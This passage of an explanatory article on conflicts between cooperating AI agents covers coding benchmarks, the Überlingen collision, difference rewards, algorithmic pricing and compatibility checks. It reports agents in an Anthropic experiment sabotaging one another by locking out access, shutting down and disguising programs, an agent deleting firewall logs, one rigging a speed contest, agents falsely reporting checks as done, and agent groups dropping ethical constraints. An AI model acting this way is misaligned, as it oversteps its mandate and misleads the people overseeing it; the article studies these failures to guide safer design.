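The researchers confirmed that the features in each set can work together by writing a joint solution that passed every test. But in 77.3 per cent of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, so the main difficulty is fitting them together.

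The researchers compared each pair of agents with a single agent that received both features. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks succeeded, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
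| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

The paper summarises the two leading models' success rate as 25 per cent, about half that of a single agent. Its abstract gives a smaller loss, with success rates 30 per cent lower on average. That average covers all five models, including the weakest, whose success rate was already low with one agent. This does not fully explain the difference, because the losses in the table average 43 per cent, and an appendix that weights each difficulty level equally puts the loss at 41 per cent. In the final version, from October 2026, Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%", which is consistent with all these figures. Diyi Yang, the senior author, described the loss as nearly half in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026).

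Dividing a job does not always cause such losses. In a comparison added to the final version, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

### Why messages did not help

Sending messages barely changed the agents' success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without messages, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with them. Messages prevented some overlaps, and GPT-5's success rate after an ordinary merge rose from 14 to 20 per cent. But the later merging steps could repair many of those overlaps anyway, so the advantage disappeared.

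One pair of agents worked on a function that groups items in a list. The first agent had to add an option that controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same group, and the second had to add an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly made the function ignore capitalization by default. The second reported the opposite default, neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

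Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents coordinated where to edit but neglected to agree on what the code should do. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included instructions to avoid merge conflicts by specifying exact files and line numbers, but no similar instructions to agree on default values or the meaning of each option.

The researchers also examined 50 failed runs by hand and identified three causes. In 21 runs the cause was expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly described its work but the other acted as if that work did not exist. In 16 it was commitment, as when an agent promised to add a check and reported that it had done so, but left it out. In the other 13 it was poor communication, such as unanswered questions. The final version of the paper treats expectation and commitment as one cause and adds another, trouble using version control tools such as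 Git.

### Results with newer models

The gap has since narrowed on the same tasks. In May 2026, the benchmark's own project reported that two GPT-5.5 agents sharing a Git repository passed 51 per cent of tasks, compared with 56 per cent for one agent (CooperBench, 2026). A difference that small could partly be chance. The improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model, because the agents also had different tools. Sharing a repository also caused a new problem. In 32 per cent of pairs, the agents copied each other's changes until both submitted the same code, often with only one of the two features.

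The gap is still large on tasks that need closer coordination. Mediratta and colleagues built 155 pairs of requests that two developers might make independently. In complementary pairs, the agents must agree on something they share, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. In competing pairs, the obvious solutions clash, for example when both developers want the same position in a command for different options. The paper calls these pairs contradictory, but a design that satisfies both requests always exists.

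The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. One agent given both requests succeeded on 62 per cent of competing pairs and 86 per cent of complementary pairs. Two agents that did not know about each other succeeded on 16 and 57 per cent, respectively. Six combinations of other models and agent software showed the same pattern. The researchers chose requests that need coordination, so these rates do not measure how often agents in ordinary projects produce incompatible code.

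In 58 per cent of failures on competing pairs, both agents' changes passed their own tests but no combination of the two worked, and nearly all of these changes overlapped. In 53 per cent of failures on complementary pairs, the changes merged cleanly but used different names, inputs or data formats.

The agents' messages were better than in the first CooperBench experiments, and most addressed the shared code. But agents left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21 to 23 per cent before making their first edit, and an agreement is of limited use if it arrives after an agent has written its code.

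### Avoiding conflict by not sharing files

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on larger swarms of 10 to 80 agents. The agents in each swarm ran on the same model and had 12 hours to build a fantasy game using a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic tried prompts that told agents to form teams, prescribed the types of team or made one agent the chief executive, but the choice of prompt made little difference.

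As the swarms grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them. Their agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 merged most of the pull requests they opened.

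Anthropic also measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. The share was very low for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so these models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with a relatively high share of code from other agents.

Having agents work in separate files prevents overlapping edits but not hidden mismatches. The agent that renamed "free_beds" and the agent that added the discharge page could have worked in different files and still caused the same failure. A high merge rate also does not show that the product works. All the swarms made bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players.

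### Two authorised instructions at Überlingen

Incompatible instructions can come from sources that each have the authority to give them. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course at the same altitude over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other by radio, told the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the Boeing crew followed the system, and both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

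Either source could have separated the aircraft. If both crews had followed their collision-avoidance systems, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. Without those systems, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Russian jet descended beneath it.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation found in 2004 that the immediate causes were that the controller reacted late and the Russian crew descended against the collision-avoidance system's instruction. It also found that the rules for using these systems were incomplete, varied between organisations and partly contradicted one another. The Russian crew's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important and described the system as an additional aid. The danger was already known, because two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001.

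International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system, unless following it would endanger the aircraft, even when a controller instructs them otherwise. This is a precedence rule, which settles in advance which of two instructions a person should obey. Giving the system precedence makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller had instructed only one.

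A precedence rule also needs a way to inform whoever is overruled. The Zurich controller did not know about the system's instruction and repeated his own. Pilots must now report that they are following the system, and the controller then stops directing that aircraft until the danger has passed. In the invented hospital, a rule might send the nurse to an emergency before a routine transfer. Unless the agent that requested the transfer is told, it will keep planning as if the nurse were on the way.

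A precedence rule is less suitable for overlaps and hidden mismatches because it chooses one change and discards the other. The hospital needs both the new function name and the discharge page, so it would do better to make the two changes compatible.

### Handoffs, interfaces and integration tests

In a structured handoff, one agent finishes its work and records what it has changed, and the next agent starts from the result. A handoff can help even without a record. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, letting the second agent start from the first agent's finished code raised success on competing pairs from 16 to 54 per cent, with almost the same amount of computing. However, the second agent has to wait for the first to finish.

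Agents overwrote the previous agent's work in 30 per cent of handoffs when they could also see the history of edits, up from 15 per cent when they could not. The transcripts suggest that they often mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own task. A handoff record should therefore explain why each change was made and which request it serves.

An agent that changes code should tell other agents what they need to know to use it. When Xia and colleagues gave agents a short message listing the new names, required inputs or output formats, 82 per cent of the runs on Django functions succeeded. But the researchers generated these messages from completed changes. An agent that is still working may not know its final design, so its messages could be less useful.

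An interface is the set of names, inputs and outputs that other people's code relies on. A clear interface lets agents work at the same time, if nobody changes it without warning. If the agent that renamed "free_beds" had supported both names for a few months, the discharge page would have worked. An interface should also include default values and units, but it may still omit a rule that other code depends on, such as clearing the cache after every price change.

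Integration tests, which check the combined result, can catch a mismatch that the agents did not anticipate, but only if a test exercises it. When Mediratta and colleagues gave parallel agents only the tests for their own requests, Opus 4.8 agents still succeeded in only 38 per cent of competing pairs, while one agent with all the tests reached 98 per cent.

Testers also need to run the same tests on each change alone and on the combination. Xia and colleagues at first ran only each change's own task's tests on it, so when one change alone broke the other task's tests, it looked like a conflict between the two changes. Nearly all the apparent conflicts in Django's history disappeared when they corrected this.

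Organisations can avoid testing every pair of changes by accepting changes one at a time and running all the tests on the combined program each time. For the hospital's developers, 30 changes would then require 30 rounds of testing instead of 435, one for each pair. This works for code because a test can run in minutes and do no harm. The hospital cannot test two instructions to a nurse this way, because having the nurse try to follow both could harm a patient.

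### Giving the whole job to one agent

For a small job, the simplest solution is often to let one agent do everything. A single agent was more successful than two parallel agents in all these comparisons. It was also slightly cheaper in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment with Opus 4.8.

Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing both requests. When the researchers gave each of two Opus 4.8 agents the other's request and told them to solve both together, success on competing pairs rose to 56 per cent, close to the single agent's 62 per cent. The computing cost was 2.7 times the single agent's, and in 15 per cent of the conversations one agent implemented both requests while the other withdrew.

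Another option is to make one agent responsible for combining the work. CooperBench's rerun included teams in which two agents shared a task list and notes, and one of them, the lead, merged and tested both features. These teams passed 61 per cent of tasks, compared with 56 per cent for a single agent. They were slower, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes and 12 seconds after its teammate finished. The lead was also a single point of failure, and most of the teams' failures came from merged code that would not run.

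One agent cannot do every job in a large organisation. Mediratta and colleagues note that requests may come from thousands of people, and collecting them in one place would cause delays. In the hospital, a single agent would also need the combined permissions of the surgical, nursing and finance departments, so one error could affect all three. If two instructions sent the same nurse to different rooms at seven o'clock, a single agent might notice the clash sooner than two separate agents would, but it would still need a rule for choosing between them.

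## Legitimate objectives that damage a shared goal

Agents can also conflict because of their objectives, even before anyone receives an instruction. Suppose the theatre agent in the invented hospital scores 2 points for scheduling extra operations in the evening, and the staffing agent scores 1 point for cutting the evening shift. Both objectives are reasonable, because extra operations alone are worth 2 to the hospital and a shorter shift alone is worth 1. Together, the two changes are worth −5, because patients come out of surgery to a ward without enough nurses. The table lists each agent's score and the value to the hospital.

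| | Staffing agent keeps the shift | Staffing agent cuts the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre agent adds no operations | 0, 0; hospital 0 | 0, 1; hospital 1 |
| Theatre agent adds operations | 2, 0; hospital 2 | 2, 1; hospital −5 |

The theatre agent gains 2 points by adding operations and the staffing agent gains 1 point by cutting the shift, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore act, and the hospital loses 5. Messages between them would not help, because neither agent's best choice depends on the other's plans.

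The agents themselves lose nothing, and their combined 3 points is the highest total in the table, so a manager who looked only at their scores would see two successes. This gives them no reason to want a different outcome, unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by betraying the other but end up worse off when both do it than if they had cooperated. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated version of that game and let them communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their own rewards.

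Testing either hospital agent alone would make its objective look perfect. When only one agent acts, its score exactly equals the hospital's gain.

### Scores that add up to the shared goal

One possible fix is to make the agents' scores add up to the hospital's result, so that at least one agent's score includes the loss. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) explains why this is not enough. The paper studies agents that route data through a network and illustrates the problem with Braess' paradox, an example about roads.

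Six drivers travel between two towns, three on each of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch and a long stretch. The travel time on a narrow stretch is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and the travel time on a long stretch is 50 plus the number of drivers on it. Each driver's trip therefore takes 83 units of time (30 on the narrow stretch and 53 on the long one).

A new road then connects the routes, so a driver can use both narrow stretches and avoid the long ones. The new road costs 10 plus the number of drivers on it. The first driver to switch pays 81 instead of 83, but raises the other five drivers' total cost by 28. A second driver then saves 1 by switching too. Two drivers now use each of the three routes, everyone pays 92, and no driver can pay less by changing route alone.

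The total travel time was always the sum of the drivers' own times, and each driver tried to keep their own time short, yet the new road made all six trips longer. An organisation could have the same problem if it gave its agents a fast shared service that each had good reason to use.

### Factored objectives and difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's score exactly when it raises the value of the shared goal. This has to hold for every agent, whatever the others are doing. The hospital's scores meet this condition only when the other agent does nothing. If the staffing agent has already cut the shift, adding operations raises the theatre agent's score by 2 but lowers the hospital's result by 6, from 1 to −5.

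The simplest factored system scores every agent by the shared result, but agents may find it hard to learn from that score. Suppose one of the hospital's 100 agents is choosing between two options whose effects on the hospital's result differ by 1, while each of the other 99 raises or lowers that result by 1 at random every evening. The agent would have to try each option on nearly 800 evenings before the difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier work by Wolpert and Tumer, adds that a shared score requires central communication, because each agent has to receive a result that depends on all of them.

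A difference reward removes most of this noise. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, define it as the shared value minus what that value would have been if the agent had taken a default action and the others had acted as they did:

Dᵢ = G(all agents' actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so changing that action changes Dᵢ and the shared value G by the same amount. The system is therefore factored. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film, because it roughly compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

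In the hospital, the default can be to do nothing. If both agents act, the hospital's result is −5. Without the extra operations it would have been 1, so the theatre agent scores −5 − 1 = −6. Without the staffing agent's action it would have been 2, so the staffing agent scores −5 − 2 = −7.

| | Staffing agent keeps the shift | Staffing agent cuts the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre agent adds no operations | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
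| Theatre agent adds operations | 2, 0 | −6, −7 |

The two penalties add up to 13 even though the hospital loses only 5. Either agent could have prevented the loss by holding back, so each agent's score includes the full effect of that agent's decision. The scores are meant to guide choices, and they need not add up to the hospital's result.

Both agents acting is no longer stable, because either would gain by stopping. There are now two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria: either only the theatre agent acts and the hospital gains 2, or only the staffing agent acts and the hospital gains 1. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) measures such shortfalls by the price of anarchy, which is the value of the worst stable outcome divided by the best value attainable (one half in this case).

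The agents still have to coordinate on one of the two outcomes. If they decide at the same moment and each expects the other to hold back, both act and the hospital loses 5. If each expects the other to act, neither does, and the hospital gains nothing. Announcing their plans would now help them avoid both failures.

The order of decisions also affects the outcome. Suppose the staffing agent decides at noon and the theatre agent at three. With the difference reward above, the staffing agent scores 1 for cutting the shift and 0 for keeping it, so it cuts, and the hospital gets the worse of the two stable outcomes. If the staffing agent were instead scored on the hospital's whole result, and could predict that the theatre agent would add operations to a full shift, it would keep the shift and score 2.

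Wolpert and Tumer deal with this by resetting everything that the agent's decision affects, including other agents' later choices. In this example, doing so gives the staffing agent 2 for keeping the shift and 1 for cutting it. But somebody has to work out what each decision affects, and Wolpert and Tumer could only approximate this in their experiments.

### Calculating what would have happened

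Calculating an agent's difference reward requires the value of a hypothetical evening in which that agent took a default action instead. Castellini and colleagues point out that this takes either the complete formula for the shared value or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. They also warn that choosing a suitable default can be hard. In the hospital's one-evening example, a different default would shift an agent's scores for both options by the same amount, so it would not change which option was better, though it could affect how easily the agent learns.

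The calculation is easier for agents that work only with text. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a way to train language models that work together, such as one that proposes reasoning and another that writes the final answer. The method estimates each agent's credit by removing that agent's contribution and keeping the others fixed. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that when the written record contains everything that matters, a developer can change one agent's action and rerun the rest of the conversation.

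A hospital cannot repeat an evening with one agent idle, so it would need a model of how patients fare with different numbers of nurses. It would also have to decide how much harm to patients counts as a loss of 5. If the model underestimated that harm, the agents would act on that error.

Rough estimates can still be an improvement. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulated networks, routing costs were up to 32 per cent higher when each agent sent data by its own lowest-cost path than when agents used the scores, even though the agents using the scores had less information. Traffic costs in those simulations followed known formulas, but much of the cost of poor nursing care may never appear in the hospital's records.

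Many language-model agents also receive their objectives as written instructions and do not learn from a score after each evening. A difference reward could help when developers train such agents, or when a program ranks the options they propose. But an agent simply told to "maximise your difference reward" would have to guess how the evening would have gone without it.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

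Objectives can also combine badly over time when each program reacts to the other's last move. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, found the two copies priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, while used copies started at $35.54, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

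According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), Eisen traced the prices to two automatic rules. One seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's. The other, bordeebook, set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule can make sense on its own. Profnath would always have the cheaper new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged more so that it could buy profnath's copy to fill an order and still make a profit.

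If either seller had tested its rule against a competitor with a fixed price of $35, the resulting price would have looked normal, at $34.94 for profnath and $44.47 for bordeebook. But the two rules reacted to each other, so every full cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, a rise of about 27 per cent.

| Full cycles | Profnath's price | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
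| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

January Magazine notes that Eisen followed the prices from 8 to 18 April, so ten cycles works out to about one a day. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) reports that the price peaked on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

Two rules of this kind push prices up if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and down if it is below 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27, both prices would have drifted slowly downwards. Neither seller could calculate the product from its own rule alone, so checking each rule separately could not have shown which way prices would move.

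The damage here was easier to prevent than the hospital's loss, because a maximum price in either program would have limited both prices. In the hospital, an agent cannot tell whether its action is harmful without some information about what the other agent is doing.

Both sellers presumably wanted to sell a book, but their fixed formulas together made that almost impossible. The sellers were separate businesses, and this was not collusion, since nobody was likely to pay either price. Buyers could still get a cheap used copy.

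### Three agents, one program and three languages

The booksellers' programs could change only a price. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents with much more freedom received objectives that could not all be met.

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. In each episode, three agents running on the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held an application's server-side code, or backend, written in Python. Each agent had to convert the backend to a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

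Every model it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then began sabotaging one another. They cut off one another's access, shut down competing programs and disguised some of their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent stopped taking part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
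- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Truces ended 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the two oldest models compared, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure doesn't cover what happened before the truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access before they reached an agreement. Anthropic concluded that the Mythos models were not strictly better at resolving such conflicts, because they often locked the other agents out first. More capable agents can also use force more quickly.

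In many of the episodes that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful programs and asked for a person to intervene.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest application. In one, the agent responsible for the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The others accepted the result and gave up their own tasks. This ended the sabotage, but none of the users who had assigned those tasks had agreed to let a speed test choose the language.

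### From valid instructions to invalid conduct

Each agent in Anthropic's experiment started with a legitimate task that included replacing the Python program. An agent that did not know about the others could reasonably treat an unexpected change as a fault and restore its own version. At that stage, the agents were in conflict but still acting within their mandates.

The agents went beyond their task when they began disabling other agents' access, shutting down those agents' programs and disguising their own, even though their permissions allowed much of this. The same was true of the patching agent that deleted firewall logs. In one episode, a Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and described the idea as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues".

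The sabotage was therefore invalid, but it arose from a conflict between valid instructions. Testing each agent alone would probably not have revealed it, because the agent would have had no rivals to lock out. Compatible instructions would have removed the cause. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but the three agents could still have spent four hours replacing one another's work.

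The experiment's severe conditions limit how far its results apply to ordinary organisations. All three agents ran on the same model, so they were likely to misread the situation in the same way. They had broad permissions, and Anthropic did not report a comparison with narrower ones. At least two agents had to fail because the backend could not be written entirely in three different languages, whereas agents in many real conflicts could compromise. The results show that capable agents can escalate from legitimate tasks to sabotage, but not how often this happens.

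### Agents with one goal that lose a constraint

Agents that share a goal may still break limits on how to reach it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups running on the same model. The agents in each group had different roles but worked towards one result, so the study does not test opposed objectives like those of the theatre and staffing agents.

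The researchers used 12 tasks in which business success and ethical conduct pulled in different directions. In ten of them, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted to earn more from its loans. These scenarios came from cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies and individuals. The other two were software tasks:

- **News recommendations:** choose 50 articles that attract as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation. The researchers gave false articles more views on average.
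- **Sepsis treatment:** decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times. Language models graded the proposals against a rubric for business value and another based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For the software, they ran the finished programs and measured views, misinformation, costs and missed cases. The table shows how much higher or lower the groups scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from adding the paper's estimates.

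| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Groups of Opus 4.1 agents did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings but was unchanged for news recommendations, though both single agents and groups behaved more ethically there than Opus 4.1's. Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and GPT-5-mini's groups often failed to send emails in the right format. The paper's April 2026 version had "are" in its title where the current version has "can be", and these results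 support the more cautious wording.

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than groups did, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Shen and colleagues estimate that refusals account for about 22 per cent of the gap in ethics scores between groups and single agents for Opus 4.1. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored the groups lower, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. The raters were not ethics experts, and only one person rated each proposal.

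The transcripts suggest how the constraint disappeared. A managing agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider whether the plan was ethical. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewing agents often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

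In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the group's top 50 articles, compared with 20 per cent of the single agent's. The group's selection attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million. Both missed the target of less than 5 per cent misinformation.

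This may have been a misunderstanding rather than a decision to put views first. The code gave likely misinformation a high "priority", which would make sense in a list of articles for fact-checkers to review. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that poor coordination can cause alignment failures. The result is just as harmful to the organisation that publishes the articles, but the remedy is different. An integration test that measured misinformation in the final list would have caught this error without any change to the agents' ethics.

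### Priority rules

A priority rule is the simplest solution to the hospital's problem. The theatre agent could decide by three o'clock whether to add operations, and the staffing agent could cut the shift only if none were added. The hospital would then gain 2 whenever extra operations were possible, and 1 on evenings when no patients were waiting. Neither agent would need a new objective, because the rule prevents them from adding operations and cutting the shift on the same evening.

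The ranking can become outdated. If the hospital started adding only minor operations worth 0.5, the rule would still put them ahead of a shorter shift worth 1. The hospital could give priority only to operations that meet a minimum value, but it would need to know roughly what each operation was worth.

A rule also helps only with clashes that somebody has anticipated. In Anthropic's experiment, "the earliest request wins" would have settled which agent should continue, if all three had known the rule and when each request was made. But the earliest request might have been for a language that the organisation no longer wanted. A central manager that dictates choices removes the need for a separate rule for every clash, but Wolpert and Tumer warn that this approach can be brittle and hard to extend to large systems.

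### Shared objectives

A shared objective covers more situations than a rule because agents can apply it to clashes that nobody predicted. If the theatre and staffing agents both aimed for the best result for the hospital, neither would knowingly choose the combination that leaves the hospital 5 worse off. They would still have to tell each other their plans, because a shared objective has the same two stable outcomes as the difference reward.

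They would also need much more information. The staffing agent can use its own records to count the hours it saves, but it cannot judge the effect on the hospital without records on operations, patients and nurses. Giving it access to all of these would remove some of the protection that separate permissions provide.

Shen and colleagues' results suggest another weakness, which is that agents may lose an important constraint as they divide an objective into smaller jobs. The hospital could repeat the constraint, such as "never leave a nurse with more than four patients", in each agent's instructions for every assignment. But the theatre agent does not control the number of nurses, so it could follow that instruction only if it could check the roster and reserve staff.

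### Stopping to ask a person

When agents have incompatible instructions, asking a person is often the only legitimate way to resolve the conflict. The three agents in Anthropic's experiment could discover that they had different target languages, but they could not work out from their instructions which one the organisation wanted.

It would be wasteful for the theatre agent to ask every time whether the staffing agent will cut the shift. If the chance of a cut is known to be 2 per cent, adding operations without asking improves the hospital's result by 1.84 on average (a 98 per cent chance of gaining 2 and a 2 per cent chance of losing 6). Asking first, and adding operations only if the shift will stay, raises the average improvement to 1.96. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the result by less than 0.12 itself. If the chance of a cut were 50 per cent, adding operations without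 asking would worsen the result by 2 on average, doing nothing would leave it unchanged, and asking first would improve it by 1.

In this case the agent could check the roster instead of interrupting anyone, if the roster already showed the cut. A person would need to step in only if both agents tried to act and no rule set the order.

An agent also has to recognise that it is in a conflict. In Anthropic's experiment, agents typically began by treating the others as hostile, and some asked for help only after causing damage. A visible event, such as another program undoing the agent's change twice, would be a more reliable trigger. The agent would then stop, leave the current version in place and report both sets of instructions.

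If only one agent stops to ask a person, the others carry on, and their changes may prevail just because they did not ask. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, an agent that would wait for approval when alone may act without it when other agents are present, for a similar reason. Ordinary software could remove that advantage by freezing changes to the backend for all three agents as soon as one reported a conflict. The application would keep running in whichever version was installed, and an agent would gain nothing by rushing ahead while a person decided.

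## How to check whether agents are compatible

An organisation can find many conflicts before they do harm by comparing what its agents use, change and aim for. A compatibility check tests whether particular agents can run together without breaking a joint constraint. It can follow seven steps:

1. Collect a declared footprint for each agent, which lists the resources it uses and its limit on each, the data it reads and writes, the tasks it owns, and its objective.
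2. Add up the agents' limits on each shared resource and compare the total with the supply.
3. Find every record that several agents may change and every task that several agents may do.
4. Compare the objectives and mark those that pull in opposite directions.
5. Run the agents together in a simulation.
6. Watch the group's totals once the agents are in use.
7. Repeat the check after any change to an agent.

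The table applies these steps to the theatre, ward and staffing agents in the invented hospital, where 24 patients ended up with five nurses one evening.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Footprints | The theatre and ward agents both use the bed list | The theatre agent's patients need nurses, which its footprint does not mention |
| Limits | 24 full beds need six nurses, and the ward agent may keep only five | The same problem, if the tester adds up beds and nurses separately |
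| Writes and tasks | Both agents can fill one bed or order a porter for one patient | The nurse shortage, which needs no shared record or task |
| Objectives | One agent adds work for nurses while another limits their hours | How much harm the two do together |
| Simulation | The breach at eight o'clock, if the test includes a nearly full ward with little overtime left | Evenings that nobody thought to simulate |
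| Group totals | At half past five, 24 patients due on a ward with five nurses | Harm that no figure measures, such as hurried care |
| Repetition | A fourth agent that also borrows nurses | Changes that nobody reports, such as a supplier's update to the model |

How early a monitor raises the alarm depends on which patients it includes in the total. If it counted only those already on the ward, it would raise the alarm at eight, too late to postpone their operations. If it also counted booked patients, the alarm would come two and a half hours earlier, when staff could still postpone an operation or try to get the sixth nurse back.

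### What footprints leave out

Developers tend to declare what an agent touches directly. The theatre agent never opens the roster, so its developer has no obvious reason to mention nurses.

Testers can compare the declared footprint with a log of what the agent does, and ordinary software can block any write that the footprint does not list. These checks catch the use of undeclared records but not indirect effects, such as the nurse hours an operation requires. They also work poorly for an agent with a web browser or a command line, because its complete footprint might list almost every record in the hospital and so overlap with every other agent's.

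A program cannot add up footprints written in ordinary language, such as "avoids disrupting other wards", but a language model can at least compare them. *SkillFusion* (2026) covers agents that combine several skills, each with its own constraints. A model labels two constraints a hard conflict if they contradict each other where both apply, a soft conflict if they compete unless somebody clarifies them, and otherwise redundant or compatible. If the model's confidence is below 0.65, the program submits the pair for a second, adversarial review. The model can compare only written constraints, and it may misread them, as language models did with most of the requirements in the translation benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed.

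### Finding rules that contradict each other

A program can look for contradictions in formal rules without running any agents. Researchers developed this approach for managing large computer networks. Moffett and Sloman (1993), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, modelled policies and analysed how they can conflict. Lupu and Sloman (1999), in *Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management*, presented a tool for this analysis, with examples from software development and medicine.

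Lupu and Sloman distinguish two kinds of policy. An authorisation policy permits or forbids a manager, which may be a program, to do something to certain objects. An obligation policy requires the manager to do something or to refrain from it. *Modality Conflicts*, a lecture slide from Imperial College London, lists three combinations that may conflict when they cover the same manager, action and object:

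- One policy requires an action, and another requires the manager to refrain from it.
- One policy permits an action, and another forbids it.
- One policy requires an action, and another forbids it.

A manager that has permission to act but a duty to refrain has no conflict, because it can obey both policies by doing nothing.

A program can find these combinations by matching the manager, action and object, without needing to know what the policies are for. Suppose the ward agent must lend out any nurse the ward does not need, and a new rule forbids agents from moving nurses during the evening handover. Both rules apply to the ward agent moving nurses, so the program flags them.

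But a match is only a potential conflict. If the ward agent lends nurses only at five o'clock and the handover is at eight, the two rules never apply at the same time. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, wrote that preventing all overlaps is neither possible nor desirable. Their techniques ignore potential conflicts that a precedence rule already settles, so users have fewer to resolve.

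Matching also misses permissions that are harmful only in combination. An accountant may be allowed both to approve payments and to sign the cheques, and these permissions don't contradict each other. *Meta-Policies*, another slide from the same college, uses this example to illustrate a rule about policies, in this case one that forbids the same person to do both. Somebody has to think of each such rule. The hospital's limit of four patients per nurse is similar, because the three agents' own rules don't contradict one another.

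### What a constraint solver adds

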